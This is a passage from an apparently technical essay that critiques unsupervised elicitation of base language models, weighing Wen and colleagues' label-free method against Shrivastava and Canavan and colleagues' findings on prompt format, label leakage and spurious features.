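| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Wen and colleagues call this a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor. They also cite Lin and colleagues as evidence that post-training adds little to a base model, which links their work to research on the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they don't cite the LIMA paper either. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) adds that methods like this are unsupervised only in their last step, and counts them as semi-supervised once pretraining is included.

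Much of the apparently enormous gain over the base model may come from format. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) put examples with random labels in the prompt. These examples show the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with, but give no information about which answers are right. On the three tasks in the table, this recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K solutions, accuracy was about 51% with no examples, 61% with random labels and 68% with correct ones.

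Two simple additions, feeding the model's predictions back to it as new examples and removing contradictions, raised the recovered share to between 83% and 100%, still without outside labels. The base model was therefore also capable of most of the performance that random labels had not recovered.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a stray space at the end of the prompts in Wen and colleagues' code. Llama models usually predict a number after such a space, so when a space followed "The capital of France is", the output was a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly with no examples and more with randomly labelled examples.

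The format of the prompt may have mattered even more in another of Wen and colleagues' tests, where the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. People scored 60%, and the model scored about 80% with either its own labels or correct ones. Wen and colleagues got about 65% with no examples. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with no examples and only 78% with many correct labels. This leaves a gap of about 3 points for labels of any kind to close, instead of 15, much as in the invented example. Random labels lowered the score on this task, so they can mislead a model as well as show it the format.

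Shrivastava and colleagues report two other reasons for caution about the original results. On TruthfulQA, they say, the rule against contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match, so information about those labels leaked into the method. When they ran the published code on the task of choosing the better reply, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

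The best evidence that labels teach the model something new comes from larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around ten points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They conclude that larger runs probably teach the model something new. That is plausible, but correct labels might also bring out abilities the model already has that the label-free methods miss.

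### Choosing which ability to use

A model can also learn from labels which of its abilities a task requires. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model with 70 billion parameters can surely spot the word, but their method did no better than chance because nothing indicated that preference. A sentence stating the rule would probably have been enough. The last 2 points in the invented example could likewise come from labels that clarify the task without teaching a new skill.

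*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) found that models can settle on the wrong feature even when the prompt names the right one. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On GSM8K solutions, most methods lost over ten points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered scores by less than two points.

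Canavan and colleagues did not test student models fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels. Such labels would help only where they distinguish the truth from the more conspicuous feature. If people tend to mark a claim as true because someone they trust agrees with it, their labels will fit "true" and "endorsed" about equally well, and a strong model could learn either.
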